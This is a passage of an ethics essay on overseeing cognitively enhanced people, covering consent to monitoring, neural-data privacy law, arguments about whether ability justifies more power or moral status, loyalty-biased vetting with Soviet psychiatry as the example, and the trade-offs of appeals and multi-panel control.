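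A soldier who is ordered to take a cognitive enhancement has agreed to obey lawful orders, but he hasn't consented to this treatment. Armies do order medical treatment, and the US military has punished service members who refused the anthrax vaccine. But a vaccine protects the soldier and doesn't change how he thinks. While he serves, the army can justify monitoring him on the same grounds as it monitors people who guard nuclear weapons. Monitoring him after he leaves would be much harder to justify, because the army created the risk and he had no choice. The army should not order anyone to accept an enhancement that it cannot reverse.

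A person enhanced as an embryo has not agreed to anything. Parents can consent to treatment for a child, but they are supposed to act in the child's interest, and lifelong monitoring would mainly serve other people. Their authority also ends when the child grows up. Other people have no duty to accept lifelong state supervision in return for being born, or for a gift they could not refuse. The same applies to her, even if the enhancement made her brilliant, or if her parents selected her from several embryos and she might never have existed without the programme.

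One way to test a proposed check is to ask whether it would also apply to someone born equally clever. No government monitors mathematicians because they have an IQ of 160, so monitoring an enhanced person of the same ability would penalise her for her parents' decision to enhance her. The test cannot be applied to someone whose ability is far beyond the human range, because there is nobody to compare her with.

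If one such person in 10,000 would attempt a catastrophe, as assumed earlier, monitoring them all would burden 9,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. That may be worthwhile if the catastrophe could kill millions. But the justification would then be the danger to others, as with quarantine, and the gatekeeper would need evidence that the monitoring worked and that nothing less intrusive would be enough. Checks on dangerous activities, such as handling deadly viruses, are easier to justify because they can apply to everyone who does the work.

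### Mental privacy and the law

Mental privacy is a person's ability to keep her thoughts and feelings to herself. A recipient who knows an overseer reads her letters can choose what to write, but she cannot fully control what her brain does in a scanner. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* describes a jury of 20 members of the British public, convened in 2026 on behalf of the UK's data protection regulator. The jurors strongly agreed that this lack of control makes brain data fundamentally different from other personal data.

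Mental privacy also protects people from being misjudged. A loyal recipient who wants to warn the gatekeeper about a weakness might imagine in detail how she could betray him. A scan might detect the thought without revealing why she had it.

UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers recordings of the brain and nerves, as well as data such as eye movements and heart rate if someone could use them to infer a mental state. Under the Recommendation, governments should require explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects such data. They should also prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control, forced conformity, or arbitrary or unlawful surveillance of mental states. Employers may use neurotechnology only on workers who have agreed and can opt out at any time.

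A gatekeeper who followed these rules could scan a willing employee but could not hold her to a promise of lifelong scanning. He might not be allowed to dismiss her for opting out, since the threat of dismissal could count as coercion. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that governments should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnological enhancement, which would rule out ordering the soldier to accept an implant. But the Recommendation is not legally binding, and it probably doesn't cover embryo selection, because that doesn't involve a device or procedure that acts on the nervous system.

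Chile went further in October 2021, when its president signed a constitutional amendment that protects brain activity and data, according to the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group. In August 2023, the Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-scanning headsets. Context reports that the court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase the data it had collected on Guido Girardi, a former senator who had proposed the amendment.

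The ruling leaves open how far protection extends to a score or profile that software produces from brain activity. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the constitution doesn't settle this either. A gatekeeper might have to delete a recipient's recordings but be allowed to keep a report that rated her as resentful. Girardi's case also concerned a commercial product, so it is weak evidence of how the court would treat a government that monitored someone for public safety.

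The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case. Six states have passed their own laws. The table draws on Victory's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (2025) for the first four states, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) for Vermont, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* for Delaware.

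| State | In force from | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Data from the brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Applies only to data used, or meant for use, in identifying people |
| California | January 2025 | The same | Leaves out anything inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology | Leaves out pupil size, movement and breathing; may bind only companies that handle genetic data |
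| Vermont | May 2026 | Six general rights, including the right to change one's mind about neurotechnology | Contains no penalties |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Data from the brain and spinal cord | Leaves out other nerves |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, which companies may process only with consent and for a proportionate purpose | Mostly leaves out people acting as employees |

Most of these laws would let a company monitoring a recipient collect her brain recordings if she consented. Vermont's law protects people only from "unauthorized" access to their brain activity, and a gatekeeper could argue that a signed contract authorised the access. An earlier version, Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), would have banned anyone from recording data from a brain-computer interface, with limited exceptions.

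Even without her consent, a monitor could learn a lot from other sources. Victory notes that a person's heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech can reveal as much about her emotions as a recording of her brain. But the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) advises states to leave such data out of neural-data laws. The foundation considers it much less sensitive than neural data, and adds that the first four states to pass laws all considered and rejected broader protection. By contrast, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that protecting neural data is not enough.

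Solove and Victory are more persuasive about recipients. The program that looked for lies in recordings from a simple headset did little better than chance on new people, so a monitor would probably learn more from a year of a recipient's emails and phone calls. The neural-data laws do little to stop the monitor from collecting those, though other laws might.

In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would bar employers from using AI tools to collect workers' neural data or monitor their emotional state, according to HR Dive. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would require companies to delete a person's neural data within 30 days after she withdrew consent. Deleting the data would protect an innocent recipient who wanted to leave a monitoring programme, but it would also let a recipient who had done something wrong erase part of the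 evidence.

A gatekeeper should ask for separate consent to each use of the data. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive* (2026) gives the example of software that takes a brain signal, infers that someone is distracted and then judges her unsuitable for a job. She may have agreed to the recording without expecting the judgement. A UN report covered in dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) warns that recordings from a gaming headset might one day become evidence against the person who wore it.

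### Whether ability gives a right to rule

So far, recipients have been people who need protection from their overseers. They might also claim more power than other people, on the grounds that they would use it better. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a related idea, rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He is writing about ordinary voters, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

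1. Governments impose their decisions by force, and bad decisions can ruin or end people's lives.
2. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions if those who make them are incompetent, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence.
3. Many voters know very little about politics, or reason about it in a biased way.
4. Some system that gives more power to knowledgeable people might make better decisions than democracy does.
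5. If one does, it should replace democracy.

Brennan suggests several possible systems, in which citizens must pass a test before voting, knowledgeable citizens get extra votes, or a council of experts can veto laws but not make them.

The comparison with a jury doesn't support rule by the cleverest people available, although the argument would seem even stronger if some citizens were 50 IQ points above everyone else. A jury that weighs the evidence carefully is competent even if a group of professors would have weighed it better. Ordinary voters likewise don't become incompetent when someone more intelligent moves to their town. Enhanced rulers would therefore have to rely on the premise that they would govern better, and governing better requires good intentions as well as intelligence. Nobody has a reliable way to verify those intentions.

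In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to give orders. Similarly, a doctor may know what her neighbour should eat without having the right to control his diet. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

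He also worries that the experts might share a bias that nobody has noticed. If most educated voters came from rich families, for example, their background might harm their judgement more than their education improved it. A hundred recipients chosen by one gatekeeper could easily have a similar problem.

Brennan agrees that knowledge doesn't confer authority, but replies that incompetence can disqualify someone from having it. Passengers can take the keys from a drunk driver without claiming any right to drive the car themselves. This is a fair answer to Estlund's main point, though it doesn't remove the worry about hidden bias. The number of people disqualified also matters. If a voting test were so hard that only enhanced people could pass, it would in effect make them the rulers.

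### Whether enhanced people would matter more

A more extreme claim is that enhanced people would have a higher moral status, so that their lives and interests would count for more than other people's. Allen Buchanan argues against this in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On the view he defends, people have equal status because they all meet a threshold, which is the ability to understand and act on reasons. A brilliant judge may reason much better than a slow clerk, but both are above the threshold, so she has no stronger right to life, and raising her IQ further would not give her one.

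Enhancement could raise moral status only if it created a capacity different enough to set a higher threshold. Buchanan finds it hard to imagine such a capacity, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a mouse could not imagine human reasoning either. Anyone who claims to have such a capacity should still have to prove it, particularly since people who cannot imagine it could not check the claim. Buchanan worries more that enhanced people might wrongly believe that others matter less, and treat them accordingly.

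Equal moral status doesn't guarantee equal legal powers. Children, for example, matter as much as adults but cannot sign a mortgage. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has pointed out that whether someone counts as competent depends partly on how difficult their society makes its contracts and institutions. If enhanced people became the majority and designed contracts and institutions to suit their own abilities, ordinary adults might struggle to manage their own affairs, and the majority might start making decisions for them.

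The threshold argument also protects recipients. If they are above the threshold like everyone else, a gatekeeper may not treat them as dangerous equipment, however much that would help public safety.

Moral enhancement raises a harder problem for equality. Robert Sparrow argues in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014) that if biologists could reliably identify some people as more moral than others, it would be difficult to explain why those people should not have more political power. Estlund's reply still applies, because being good doesn't entitle someone to rule either, but voters might find it less convincing if the would-be rulers had been certified as more moral. Sparrow adds that people might hand power to whoever passed a test of morality even if the test were false, as long as they believed in it.

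### How a test of values becomes a test of loyalty

Such a test would give great power to whoever ran it, and Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could misuse tests that detect malevolence. It therefore matters who appoints the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper whom the president can appoint and dismiss will probably approve the president's friends. A company's gatekeeper depends on people who want to sell access. A panel appointed partly by the opposition, with long fixed terms, would be harder to control.

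Honest gatekeepers might also end up selecting for loyalty. They cannot observe values directly, so they look for signs such as respect for rules and willingness to accept supervision. People who think the programme is unjust will tend to do badly on both.

Suppose half of the candidates are critics of the government, and the test rejects 30 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of the others. After one round of testing, critics make up 44 per cent of those who remain. After three rounds, perhaps for entry and two promotions, they make up

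0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.9³) ≈ 32 per cent.

If the gatekeeper then recruits his assessors from the survivors, they may think it natural that critics fail.

The Soviet Union went much further. General Pyotr Grigorenko campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland. After his arrest in Tashkent in 1969, a commission of local psychiatrists found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a second commission declared him mentally ill, partly because of his ideas about reforming society. It explained the first commission's finding by treating his orderly behaviour and coherent speech as typical of his condition. He remained confined until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him a few years later found no mental illness.

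Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed other dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of the illness in which the patient could seem almost normal. Semyon Gluzman, a psychiatrist who helped write an independent report disputing Grigorenko's diagnosis, later spent seven years in a labour camp. The Soviet psychiatric society left the World Psychiatric Association in 1983, when it was likely to be expelled over these abuses.

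Some Soviet psychiatrists probably believed their diagnoses. A man who gave up a general's career to defend strangers was behaving very unusually, and they had learned to see such behaviour as a symptom. A gatekeeper could make the same mistake about a recipient who objects to monitoring on principle, by assuming that only someone with plans to hide would object.

The second commission's reasoning is also uncomfortably close to the earlier argument that good behaviour is weak evidence of good values. But good behaviour is not evidence of bad values, even if bad recipients imitate good ones perfectly. A gatekeeper who counts good behaviour against a recipient leaves her no way to clear her name.

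In a democracy, independent courts, a free press and opposition parties would make such abuses less likely, but they would help much less if the enhancement programme were secret.

A gatekeeper could also abuse his power to withdraw an enhancement. Suppose a member of parliament has an implant that makes her the most capable person in her party, and the gatekeeper can switch it off. Even without an open threat, she would know that she could lose the use of it if she voted to cut his budget.

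### What safeguards cost

Critics of secret vetting usually ask for published criteria, a right of appeal and control by more than one body. Published criteria let outsiders check whether the gatekeeper applies them fairly, which nobody could do with the White House's list of trusted partners. They also help bad candidates prepare, though the gatekeeper could limit this by publishing the standard and keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do. The gatekeeper would still have to publish grounds for rejection that are specific enough to exclude "hostile attitude".

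An appeal is useful only if the recipient knows why she failed, but the reasons might reveal an informant or a concealed test. In some British security cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can see and challenge secret evidence, but they mostly cannot discuss it with the person whose interests they represent. That person may therefore never learn, for example, that the crucial report came from a jealous colleague.

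Appeals also take time. A recipient who kept her access during a three-month appeal could do a lot of harm. The gatekeeper could instead suspend her with pay until the appeal is decided, much as the Energy Department does with people it removes from nuclear work. An innocent person would still lose three months' work and perhaps her reputation.

Plural control means that no single body can admit or reject a candidate. Suppose three panels use the imaginary test from the section on screening, at its sensitive threshold. Each wrongly rejects 16 per cent of good candidates and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad ones. If the panels err independently, the results depend on how many must agree.

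| Rule for admission | Good candidates rejected | Bad candidates admitted | Can one corrupt panel exclude its critics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 16% | 20% | Yes |
| All three must approve | 41% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Two of three must approve | 7% | 10% | Not on its own |

Requiring all three panels to approve keeps out by far the most bad candidates, but any one panel could veto people it dislikes. A majority rule protects critics better but lets in more than ten times as many bad candidates as the unanimous rule. The advantage of either rule over a single panel would shrink if the panels shared information or used the same test. Three separate investigations would also take more staff and reveal the programme's secrets to more people.

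The rule for removing someone can be different. Any one panel might be able to suspend a recipient for two weeks, after which she would return to work unless a second panel agreed to remove her. A corrupt panel could harass its critics this way but could not remove them on its own. Two weeks might be too short to investigate a complicated plan. But if the panel already had evidence that a recipient was about to release a virus, it could call the police, who could arrest her as they would anyone else.
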